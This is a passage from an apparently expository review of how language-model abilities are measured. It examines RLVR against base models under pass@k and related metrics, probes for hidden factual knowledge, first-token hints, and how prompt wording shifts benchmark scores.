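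Measuring single tokens avoids the averaging. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) took 2,048 tokens of mathematical text from Qwen3-14B and compared the probability of each token before and after RLVR. The half of the tokens about which the base model had been most uncertain accounted for 99.8% of the change. This fits the idea that RLVR mostly settles choices about which the model was already uncertain. But the text consisted of continuations that the base model favored, so the measurement couldn't detect a step that only the trained model would take.

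### Requiring correct reasoning as well as a correct answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k overstates base models' ability because it counts correct answers reached through bad reasoning. In one example, an AIME question about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola, Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that every such rhombus is a square, contradicted what the question says about where the diagonals meet, and still arrived at the correct answer of 480. On another question, it set up some formulas for a tetrahedron, announced a result "after calculating the values" and gave the right number without calculating anything. Memorization may explain that answer better than luck, since the 2024 AIME took place before the model's release.

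Their alternative metric, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR model built on it. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as in Yue's experiments, but the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is more informative because those questions appeared after the base model's training data ended.

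The finding that RLVR helps at every K comes from two of their five tests, each with 30 questions. On MATH500 and the AMC there was little difference, since the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts. On Minerva the RLVR model showed no improvement, perhaps because it was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while many Minerva problems are from physics and have free-form answers.

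The result also depends on a language model's grading. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so an 8B model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, checked each chain of thought three times. The researchers scored the results under three rules, which required at least one, at least two or all three checks to approve a chain.

A judge can be too lenient or too strict. Leniency would favour the base model at large K, for the same reason that a faulty grader inflates pass@k. Leniency is a real possibility because the language models that Rao and colleagues used as checkers were much more lenient than human experts. If the judge was too lenient, the RLVR model's true lead would be larger than the measured one.

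A judge that is too strict is the greater threat to the conclusion. The judge had instructions to look for missing steps and calculation errors even where the answer was right. A base model that writes brief or untidy solutions could lose credit even when its ideas are sound, just as it would for the cancelling mistakes in the question about the town. An RLVR model that writes out every step would lose less. Asking the same judge three times can't correct a consistent bias toward one style, because repetition removes only random errors.

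Wen and colleagues checked some verdicts by hand, concentrating on difficult problems where the base model had reached a right answer by flawed reasoning. These cases show that many rejections are justified, but not how often the judge rejects sound reasoning. They also report that, for each difficult case, at least one of their three rules gave the correct verdict. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because whenever the three checks disagree, the most lenient rule accepts the reasoning and the strictest rejects it, so one of them must be right.

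They also offer a theorem about why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let $s$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for flawed reasoning. For a large group of attempts, the average advantage of a soundly reasoned attempt is

$$\frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, so GRPO makes sound reasoning more common on average. But if $s$ is zero, there are no sound attempts to reinforce. The theorem explains how training could turn occasional good reasoning into a habit, which Yue and colleagues accept, and says nothing about where reasoning would come from that the model never produces.

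Programming problems don't need the judge, since a program that passes thorough tests is hard to write by accident. Yue's curves crossed on programming problems too, which is the best reply to the objection that base models only guess. But Wen and colleagues cite another team's RLVR model that stayed ahead of its base model at large k on a newer set of programming problems.

### Requiring a minimum of reliability

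In another reply, Dragoi and colleagues measured how often the base model succeeds, without examining its reasoning. They used the probability problems from the OMEGA collection, which have only 30 possible answers and on which a small Qwen model reached a pass@k of 100%. They trained the same model on these problems with several RLVR algorithms and compared Cover@τ, the share of questions a model answers correctly with a probability of at least τ. The base model's coverage had dropped steeply by τ = 20%, while a trained model called KL-Cov covered the most questions at almost every threshold.

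On a harder version of the problems, unlike those in the training data, the base model again had a large lead at high k. It also had the best coverage at thresholds below 1%, but most of that advantage had disappeared by 2.5%. If the harder version has equally few possible answers, picking one of them at random would succeed 3.3% of the time, so lucky guesses could account for the base model's advantage.

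The results below are averages over five OMEGA tasks, from greatest common divisors to geometry with circles. The researchers trained on simpler versions of these tasks and tested on harder ones.

| Model | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| PPO | 18.4% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |
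| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely correct answers | 17.0% | 20.9% | 11.9% |

Every algorithm raised coverage at both thresholds, and the share of questions solved at least 80% of the time rose more than tenfold. KL-Cov, which limits how quickly training concentrates on a few kinds of answer, did best throughout. The model's developers had already trained it to follow instructions before RLVR, so the gain probably doesn't come from learning the basic skill of responding to a question.

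The table shows that RLVR makes success more reliable, including on questions harder than those in training. Yue's conclusion predicts the greater reliability, so higher coverage at 80% doesn't count against it. Dragoi and colleagues propose a stricter standard for what a model can do, under which the base model could do very little. They also grade only the final answer, so their results can't show whether the reasoning improved.

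### Problems that become solvable during training

The total number of problems solved can hide gains if a model learns to solve some problems and loses the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) therefore tracks individual problems. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and tested it on 976 problems from three other sets. The base model had failed all 256 attempts on 265 of these. After 2 epochs, the model solved 70 of the 265 at least once in 256 attempts. After 20 epochs, it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

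Many of the gains may be noise. If a problem's success probability hasn't changed and it is solved only once in two rounds of 256 attempts, that success is equally likely to fall in either round. If it is solved five times, all five successes would fall in the later round only about 3% of the time. Of the 70 problems gained after 2 epochs, 27 had at least two successes and only 3 had five or more. After 20 epochs, again only 3 had five or more.

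Even those three could be luck, because the 3% applies to a single problem and the researchers followed 976. If a problem's success probability doesn't change, it has at most about a 0.9% chance of going from no successes to five or more. Luck would produce at most about 9 such cases on average, and probably far fewer, since most problems are much too easy or too hard for this to happen. The same limit applies to losses, but there were 32 of those. The evidence is therefore strong that RLVR took problems out of reach, but only suggestive that it brought new ones within reach.

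The paper's explanation of the losses is persuasive. One success in a group of 8 attempts suggests a success probability of about 12.5%, and at that level pass@256 is already nearly 100%. Further training on the problem can therefore raise pass@1 but hardly pass@256, and it still shifts the model towards the solutions it already produces most often. On Minerva and OlympiadBench, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

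The researchers also trained only on problems that the model had failed in all 8 attempts. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on both difficult tests, whereas training on problems with more successes lowered it. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so they used a version that counts each failed attempt as −1. This makes wrong answers less likely and leaves more probability for everything else. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, also penalise wrong attempts more heavily than they reward right ones, and report consistent gains in pass@k on mathematics tests.

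A rise in pass@256 doesn't prove that the model learned to solve problems it could never solve before. If a model has a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it still has an 87% chance of failing 8 attempts in a row. So the model could already solve some of the training problems, and raising its success rate on a problem from 0.2% to 1% per attempt would raise pass@256 from 40% to 92%.

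The largest reported gains come from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sorted training problems by how many attempts a model needed, up to 256, and picked a few dozen near or just beyond that limit. They trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to these problems, then applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty. They did this three times for each of five models. Average pass@256 on two AIME contests and MATH500 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, base models failed a test problem in all 256 attempts in 538 cases, and the trained models succeeded in 226 of them.

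We can't attribute this to reinforcement learning alone, because each round included 20 to 43 solutions from the stronger model. Distillation also raised the whole pass@k curve in Yue's experiments. Cai and colleagues don't compare their method with a model trained only on those solutions. A few dozen examples may also have brought out an ability the models already had.

Some of their starting scores also look too low. The 8B model that Wen's team used to judge AIME solutions scored 0% at pass@1 and 16.7% at pass@256 on the 2024 AIME in their tests. If a length limit cut off its answers, for instance, part of the improvement could come from finishing within the limit.

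Verma's result points the other way, but it rests on only 30 mathematics problems. After 200 steps of RLVR, Qwen3-14B's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, which means it solved 19 problems instead of 20. Verma summarises this as "RL sharpens. It does not expand." But a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 64 attempts 53% of the time, so such a problem could easily count as solved in one test and unsolved in the next.

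Verma puts more weight on the 10 problems that the base model couldn't solve, none of which the trained model solved. This is weak evidence too. In the study of overtraining, the model at the end of training solved 14% of the problems that it couldn't solve earlier. At that rate, a test with 10 such problems would show no gain about a fifth of the time. Verma acknowledges that 30 problems don't allow a precise estimate and that a much longer and more varied training run might give a different result. Verma still canceled a planned longer run, partly because of this test.

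### How the cut-off for k decides the verdict

The largest k in these studies was 64 for Verma, 256 for Cai's team and up to 1,024 for Yue's and Wen's. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would succeed at an astronomically large k, but defend their values as realistic. Realistic values still cover a wide range, and the conclusion depends on which k is used. The table gives results from *Understanding Diversity Collapse* for the base model, GRPO and the paper's own method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which trains mainly on problems with few or no successes.

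| Test and model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, base | 64.5% | 83.8% | 88.2% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| MATH500, GRPO | 77.5% | 84.6% | 86.6% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| MATH500, BBG | 75.6% | 86.3% | 89.4% | 91.6% | 94.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025, base | 7.4% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 26.4% | 36.9% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 10.8% | 19.1% | 22.6% | 26.3% | 36.2% | 46.7% |
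| AIME 2025, BBG | 9.9% | 20.7% | 26.2% | 32.0% | 46.8% | 63.3% |

At k = 4, GRPO appears to widen the range of problems the model can solve on both tests. At k = 8 it appears to do so only on the AIME, and at k = 256 on neither. The base model overtakes GRPO later on the AIME because the questions are harder, which lowers the chance of success on each attempt, so its rare successes take more attempts to appear. BBG stays ahead of the base model throughout, which suggests that GRPO's loss at high k comes from how developers usually apply RLVR and that applying it differently can avoid the loss. However, BBG's lead at k = 256 is only 2 questions on MATH500 and 3 on the AIME, and it comes from a single training run.

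The same thing happens with one question. Suppose training raises a model's success probability per attempt from 0.1% to 50%. The base model almost always fails with one attempt, but it succeeds at least once 23% of the time with 256 attempts, 64% of the time with 1,024, and almost always with 10,000. The effect of training is the same whichever k is used, but a researcher would probably conclude from k = 256 that RLVR had added an ability, and from k = 10,000 that the base model already had it.

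### Disagreements about the data and about the word

Researchers mostly agree that RLVR raises pass@1, often by a lot, and that the usual methods often lower pass@k at large k, particularly when training continues long after pass@1 has levelled off.

Better experiments could settle several of the remaining disagreements. Human experts could read a random sample of the base models' rare successes, without knowing which model wrote them, to measure how many rest on sound reasoning. Thousands of attempts at the problems that seem to become solvable after training would show whether their success probabilities rose from near zero. Larger training runs would show whether the pattern holds beyond the models of 7 to 32 billion parameters used in most of these studies. Yue and colleagues leave open whether RLVR on a larger scale would eventually overtake the base model.

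Whether a success probability of 0.5% counts as an ability is a matter of definition, which no experiment can settle. Yue's team count it as one if the reasoning is sound, because their claim is about whether the model can solve a problem at all. Dragoi's team require a minimum of reliability, so they count a rise from 0.5% to 80% as a gain in what the model can do. The two teams could agree on every number in both papers and still disagree about whether RLVR adds abilities. A clearer description would give the success probability before and after RLVR and state whether the earlier successes involved sound reasoning.

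On long tasks, a new ability becomes hard to distinguish from a more reliable one. Suppose a task has 200 steps, the base model gets each step right 90% of the time, and training raises this to 99%. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the base model would complete the task about once in 1.4 billion attempts, and the trained model would complete it 13% of the time. The base model would almost never succeed at any practical value of k, so the task would look like a new ability in a pass@k comparison, even though training had only made existing skills more reliable. Yue's experiments cover single answers to self-contained problems, and the paper suggests that training over many rounds of interaction with an environment may be one way for reinforcement learning to add abilities the base model lacks.

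## Facts that models encode but do not produce

When a model fails a question 1,000 times in a row, its success probability is almost certainly below about 0.3%. Pass@k shows no more than that, because it counts only the answers the model produces. The model might still encode the right answer internally but give it too low a probability for sampling to find. Short factual questions are a good way to test for this, because naming an author or someone's spouse takes no chain of reasoning that could go wrong. A failure therefore means either that the model lacks the fact or that the fact did not reach the output.

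### Ranking answers instead of sampling them

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones. They collect many candidate answers to a question, give each a score $S$ using information from the model, and form every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer. If $A$ is the set of right answers and $W$ the set of wrong ones, the model's knowledge of the fact is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

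$$K=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbf{1}\left[S(a)>S(w)\right]$$

Random scores would give a $K$ of about 0.5. A $K$ of 1, which the paper calls perfect knowledge, means that every right answer outranks every wrong one.

$K$ depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities of the tokens the model might output. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the candidate answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the candidate correct when asked. Internal scores can also use the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Their internal score came from a probe, a small linear classifier that reads the activations for a question and a candidate answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge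 if the internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than any external one.

In one real example, Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, was asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
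| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model is more likely to generate "Volvo" than any wrong answer except "BMW", but "Volvo Buses" is the least likely of all six, so $K$ is 3/8. Adjusting for length lowers it to 2/8. When asked directly, the model rates "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally, and a tie doesn't count as ranking the right answer higher. Only the probe scores the right answer higher in all eight pairs.

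But the probe gives even its highest-ranked answer less than a 50% chance of being right. $K$ measures only how the answers are ranked, so a model can have perfect knowledge of a fact by this definition even if a classifier reading its activations would reject every answer, including the right ones. The example is also easy for the probe, since both right answers repeat a word from the question.

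The full study used about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact: who someone married, which company made a product, which label a musician recorded for and who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1. If the reference answer wasn't among the samples, the researchers added it. Another language model then marked each answer as right or wrong.

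The probe gave a higher average $K$ than the best external score for every model and every kind of fact. The average relative gap was 40%, so if the best external score had ordered 50% of pairs correctly, the probe would have ordered 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, mainly because asking Llama whether an answer was correct worked almost as well as reading its activations.

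On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. But on 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it, so pass@1,000 counts these questions as failures. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

"Never" here means never in 1,000 attempts. A larger sample would probably find some of these answers, but that makes little practical difference. The models' most probable answers were right 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the missing reference answers to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. Most of the possible gain was therefore lost because the models didn't generate the answers that the probe would have picked.

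### What the probe might be detecting

A probe is itself a trained model, so its results could reflect facts it memorised in training, such as the spouses of people in the test, rather than information in the language model. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 separate questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody asked about in training was the answer to a test question, or the other way round. Halving the training data barely changed the results. A linear classifier that wasn't trained on a couple can't identify them as married unless the activations carry that information.

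Car makers and record labels recur across questions, so a probe could still learn to favour the common ones whatever the question. This is much less of a worry for questions about marriages, where answers rarely repeat, and the probe beat the external scores there too.

The probe also appears to detect more than how plausible an answer is to the model. If it detected only plausibility, "hidden knowledge" would be a new name for token probabilities, and the probe should rank answers about as well as the probability of generating them does. It ranked them much better. Plausibility also can't explain how the probe ranked answers that the models never generated, because it would put them near the bottom.

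The probe may instead be detecting whether the model encodes the answer to the question at all. Researchers often train probes on a model's right and wrong answers to different questions. The right answers then come mostly from facts the model has encoded and the wrong ones from facts it hasn't, so a probe can score well by detecting which questions are familiar. To avoid this, Gekhman and colleagues took a right and a wrong answer from the same question. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0, used that answer as the right example, and sampled at temperature 2 until the model produced a wrong one. $K$ also guards against this problem, because it compares answers to a single question, and general familiarity raises all of their scores equally.

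Even with these controls, the probe could have learned to prefer answers that look like database entries. The right answers in training, and those the researchers added to the test, matched the reference database word for word, while the model generated the wrong answers, sometimes at a high temperature. This preference seems unlikely to explain the whole result, since many wrong candidates are also well-formed names. The counts for the marriage questions imply more than 200 different candidates per question, so a slight preference for well-formed names would seldom put the right one first. One could check this directly by adding the reference answer from a different question and seeing how often the probe ranks it first.

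The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the study compared it with only three. The probe was also trained on 2,000 labelled examples, while the external scores used none. Gekhman and colleagues didn't try to optimise their prompts, and they acknowledge that better ones might have improved the models' answers significantly. Some of the 40% gap may therefore be knowledge that the models would have produced with better prompts.

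### Facts that a model can complete but not recall

Probes need access to a model's activations, which companies rarely provide for their best models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same gap using only the models' answers. It tests 13 models, from Gemma 3 1B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, collecting eight answers to each question.

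Each fact links two things that the article mentions in order, such as a band and its bassist. Two tasks test whether a model has encoded the fact. In the first, the model has to continue the article's opening text, which is cut off just before the second of the two things. In the other, a question replaces the last sentence of that text. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers are right on either task. To test whether it knows the fact, the model has to answer four questions without the article. Two are about the bassist and two are about the band, and each pair asks the same thing in different words. The model knows the fact if it gets more than half of its answers right on all four.

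The strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned first. GPT-5.2 had encoded more than 70% of the facts that it couldn't produce even after reasoning. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion, while the share encoded but not recalled grew.

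Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the articles and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth, but it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group and only 63.3% in the second. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when the question reversed it. Earlier researchers had called this weakness the reversal curse and often took it as a sign that models store a fact in only one direction. But when Calderon and colleagues gave the models the same questions with four answers to choose from, the models could pick out answers they had failed to produce, and reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. This result held across all 13 models, though the wrong options in the reversed questions may have been easier to rule out.

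In the models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of those they hadn't encoded. These questions need no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. Thinking also made the models more consistent from one answer to the next, which is evidence against the idea that it works by producing a wider range of guesses.

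### Whether the test for encoding gives the answer away

The text before the gap contains clues but never the answer. For a band called Love and Money, it gives the city, the year the band formed and the names of three members, then stops after the word "bassist", just before the name Bobby Paterson. Someone who had never heard of the band would be unlikely to guess that name. A missing place or date might be easier to guess, because the rest of the text can narrow it down to a few candidates.

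Calderon and colleagues had a language model reject facts that looked guessable, and they tested encoding with thinking turned off so that models couldn't reason out an answer. The smallest Gemma model's 85% failure rate also shows that the text doesn't make the answers obvious. But larger models are better at both storing facts and guessing from context, so better guesses could explain some of the rise in measured encoding to 95% or more. Facts from after a model's training would make a good control, because the model can't have encoded them. The share it completed correctly would show how often the context is enough to guess the answer.

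The definitions also widen the gap between encoding and knowledge. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four others. If it had an independent 80% chance of passing each of the six, it would count as having encoded 96% of the facts and as knowing 41%, even though the two kinds of test were equally difficult. Real results on the same fact are far from independent, so the true effect is smaller. GPT-5's results on direct questions, without the reversed ones, give a better idea of the gap that remains, since it still failed to recall about 17% of the facts it had encoded.

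Encoding, in this sense, resembles an existence claim, while knowledge resembles a reliability claim. "Cannot recall" therefore describes a milder failure than the phrase suggests. A model that gives the right answer half the time doesn't know the fact by this standard, but it would almost certainly produce the answer at least once in eight attempts. Pass@8 would find many of the facts that models "cannot recall", unlike the 9% in Gekhman's study.

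Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge and failed recall may be the same thing, and that the right prompt may bring out facts that seem to exist only in a model's activations. Their study and Gekhman's used different models and questions, so neither can confirm this. A fairly direct test would be to give Gekhman's models the text that surrounds the answers they failed to produce.

### Supplying the first token

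In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tried a much smaller hint than an encyclopedia article. They started the model's answer with the first token of the right answer and let the model complete it at temperature 0. The idea came from the way the first sound of a word can help people who can't quite remember it. They tested 16 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English trivia and search questions. Their main results leave out single-token answers, where the hint would be the whole answer.

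The first-token hint corrected 22% to 49% of errors, depending on the model. For example, Llama 3.1 8B got 4,628 of 12,253 questions wrong. The hint corrected 46% of these errors but made 5.5% of the model's originally correct answers wrong. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint still corrected 40% to 50% of them for all but the three weakest models.

Starting the answer with a random token lowered accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points. With two Llama models, the researchers also tried the most probable token that didn't begin the right answer. This lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, whereas the right token raised it by 9 to 23 points on the same questions. So the gain from the right token doesn't come merely from starting the answer for the model or narrowing its options.

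These controls can't show that the models had encoded the answers, because a true hint helps even a guesser and a false one misleads them. Anyone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might say Paris without knowing. Sok and colleagues therefore swapped hints between questions in a further experiment. They paired questions that called for the same type of answer, such as a person or a place, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. They used only questions where the correct first token was not among the model's own likely candidates, and compared cases where the model had given the two tokens about equal probability. If a hint only supplies information, the model should complete "L" as London as confidently as it completes "P" as Paris.

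Four models continued more confidently after the right start on 60% to 67% of the questions, where chance would give 50%. The effect is clear but modest. If the right start always raised confidence on some questions, and either start was equally likely to do so on the rest, the first group would make up about 20% to 33% of the questions. Some of the effect might come from loose matching between questions. "Place" covers both cities and rivers, and a start that fits no river would lower the model's confidence for reasons unrelated to the fact. However, matching the types more finely reduced the effect only slightly in Llama 3.1 8B.

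Sok and colleagues also compared the hint with repeated sampling. Given 16 attempts with a written chain of thought, Llama 3.1 8B found the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the hint could correct, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70B version, the figures were 62% and 47%. Sok and colleagues treat a correct answer in these attempts as a sign that the model has encoded the fact, and they credit Calderon's team with this criterion. But Calderon and colleagues deliberately excluded thinking from their test for encoding, because a model that reasons might infer or guess the answer. A model could also get one of 16 attempts right by luck. The results show that the two methods tend to correct the same errors, which could partly be because those questions are easier.

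A model can rarely use this ability without help. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B begin its answer with each of 36 possible characters. On two-thirds of the questions, at least one of the resulting answers was right. But choosing among them by the model's own scores brought no more improvement than an ordinary search for high-probability answers. The model was more confident when continuing from the right character than from most of the others, but usually less confident than when continuing from the wrong character it had originally preferred.

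### Counting near misses as knowledge

Sok's method requires the model to finish the answer. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, use a looser measure called Hits@k, the share of questions for which the right answer appears among the k most probable tokens. They report that Llama 3 8B had a Hits@1 of 17.2% and a Hits@5 of 57.9% on questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. They take the difference as evidence that the model stores much more than it expresses.

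Most answers are longer than one token, so the researchers needed a rule for partial matches. They counted a hit if any of the k tokens shared at least three consecutive characters with the right answer. By this rule, "San" is a hit when the answer is San Francisco, although it could also be the start of San Diego or San Jose. A larger k makes such accidental matches more likely, just as it gives a guesser more chances under pass@k.

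Several signs suggest that the measure credits guesses. With k = 1, the only token that counts is the one the model would output anyway, so Hits@1 should be close to ordinary accuracy. Yet Tao and colleagues report that the same model's accuracy on DBpedia was between 5.1% and 9.8%, depending on how well known the subjects were. With k = 100, the 8B model scored 67.8% on questions about popular books, while the much larger Llama 3 70B scored 44.2%. Tao and colleagues conclude that a larger model doesn't necessarily have a richer memory, but it seems at least as likely that Hits@100 isn't measuring memory.

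The 57.9% figure is doubtful because the paper's detailed results for the same model with k = 5 are 48.3% for the best-known subjects, 42.4% for the middle group and 36.9% for the most obscure, and no average of these can reach 57.9%.

A second experiment in the same paper gives a better idea of how much the model could have answered. The prompt allowed models to reply "unsure" if they didn't know, and more than half of Llama 3 8B's replies on DBpedia were "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative. Tao and colleagues blocked these replies and had the model complete an answer starting with the most probable remaining token. On the best-known subjects, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for the 8B model and from 11.2% to 23.0% for the 70B model. The method counts only complete answers as correct, and it shows that models sometimes replied "unsure" when they could produce the right answer. Trying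 five alternative tokens instead of one would presumably find more of these cases.

### Whether right answers rest on stable knowledge

A correct answer can also make a model's knowledge look firmer than it is. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 16 open models about 4,411 facts and mathematics problems. They presented each one in its original form and in several versions that changed the wording, format, surrounding text or language, and recorded the model's activations just before it began each answer.

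Their measure of stability compares the activations for the altered question with those for the original. A change such as translation shifts the activations for every question in a similar way, so they first remove the shift that all the questions share. They then divide the remaining distance by the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind. If the result, averaged over the model's later layers, is $d$, the stability score is

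$$\frac{1}{1+d}$$

A score of 1 means that rephrasing the question didn't move the activations, and a score of 0.5 means that it moved them as far as switching to a different fact typically would. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B had an average score of 0.41, which implies an average $d$ of at least 1.4.

For questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form, Shi and colleagues then measured stability on some kinds of variation and accuracy on another kind that they had held back. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the held-back variations was 83.8% for the more stable questions and 66.3% for the less stable ones. A test that asked each question once, in its original form, would not have shown this difference.

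This is a correlation, and famous facts may well be both more stable and easier to answer in any form. The measure also adds little when predicting whether the answer to a particular question will change. Adding each item's instability to a classifier that already used which model was tested, the kind of fact and the kind of variation improved its score by 1.2 points, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. There is some evidence that the activations affect the answer causally, since copying them from the original question into the altered one usually restored the right answer, while copying them from a different question rarely did.

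A larger, more accurate model isn't necessarily more stable. The 32B version of Qwen2.5 had higher average accuracy than the 14B version (81.1% vs. 78.4%) but a lower stability score (0.480 vs. 0.545). Accuracy on one form of each question is therefore a poor guide to which model will keep answering correctly when a user rephrases the question.

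## How the prompt changes the measured ability

Because $p$ depends on the prompt as well as the model, a test with $M$ questions and $J$ prompts has $M\times J$ success probabilities, where $p_{ij}$ is the chance of success on question $i$ under prompt $j$. Most published scores use only one prompt.

The choice of prompt can change a model's score a great deal. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Another group found that Llama-2-70B-chat, an older Meta model, scored 9% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best. Interpreting such a gap requires knowing what the prompt changed.

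### What a new prompt can change

A new prompt can change which task the model performs. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested small open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with five versions of each prompt. Two of the tasks, sorting news items by topic and labelling film reviews as positive or negative, had single-sentence inputs. Moving the instruction away from the sentence lowered the accuracy of all five main models on both tasks, by 6 to 47 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 75% to 28% on the news items. The same change made little difference on two reasoning tests.

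Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest, without testing the idea, that a model may treat a lone sentence as text to continue instead of text to classify. Mistral-7B's score on the film reviews fell from 88% to 43%, which fits this idea. Random guessing would score 50%, so some of the model's replies probably weren't valid labels. A drop of that kind is weak evidence of whether the model can recognise a favourable review.

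Changing one word in a prompt can change a model's score considerably. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) includes a task in which models must write a word that doesn't contain a given letter. Flan-T5-XL, a small model from Google, succeeded 19% of the time when the instruction used "excludes" and 81% when it used "lacks". With the next smaller model in the same family, the same change lowered the score from 54% to 12%. Neither word is clearer than the other, so nobody could have picked the better prompt for each model by reading them.

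The language and format of a prompt also affect scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) notes that standard testing software puts English labels such as "Question" and "Answer" around questions in other languages. On an easy science exam, a Spanish model trailed its English counterpart by 5.3 points. Translating the two labels into Spanish cut the gap to 4.0 points.

A prompt can also tell the model to reason before answering, which helps only if the model can use the reasoning. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text on cognitive tasks designed for children. Instructions to reason step by step lowered the vocabulary scores of models with fewer than 2 billion parameters by 23.5 points. The grading program could also read fewer of these models' answers, so part of the loss came from format. Reasoning models think before they answer, regardless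 of the prompt. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight of them on questions from the American law school admission test. Telling them to reply with a single letter made no meaningful difference, but switching off the thinking phase lowered the accuracy of leading models by up to 8 points.

Finally, a prompt can supply information, as the first-token hints in Sok's experiments did, whereas the other changes help a model use what it already has. If the prompt contains a fact or rule the model needs, a success shows only that the model can do the task when given that fact or rule.

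### Teaching GPT-3 to reject nonsense

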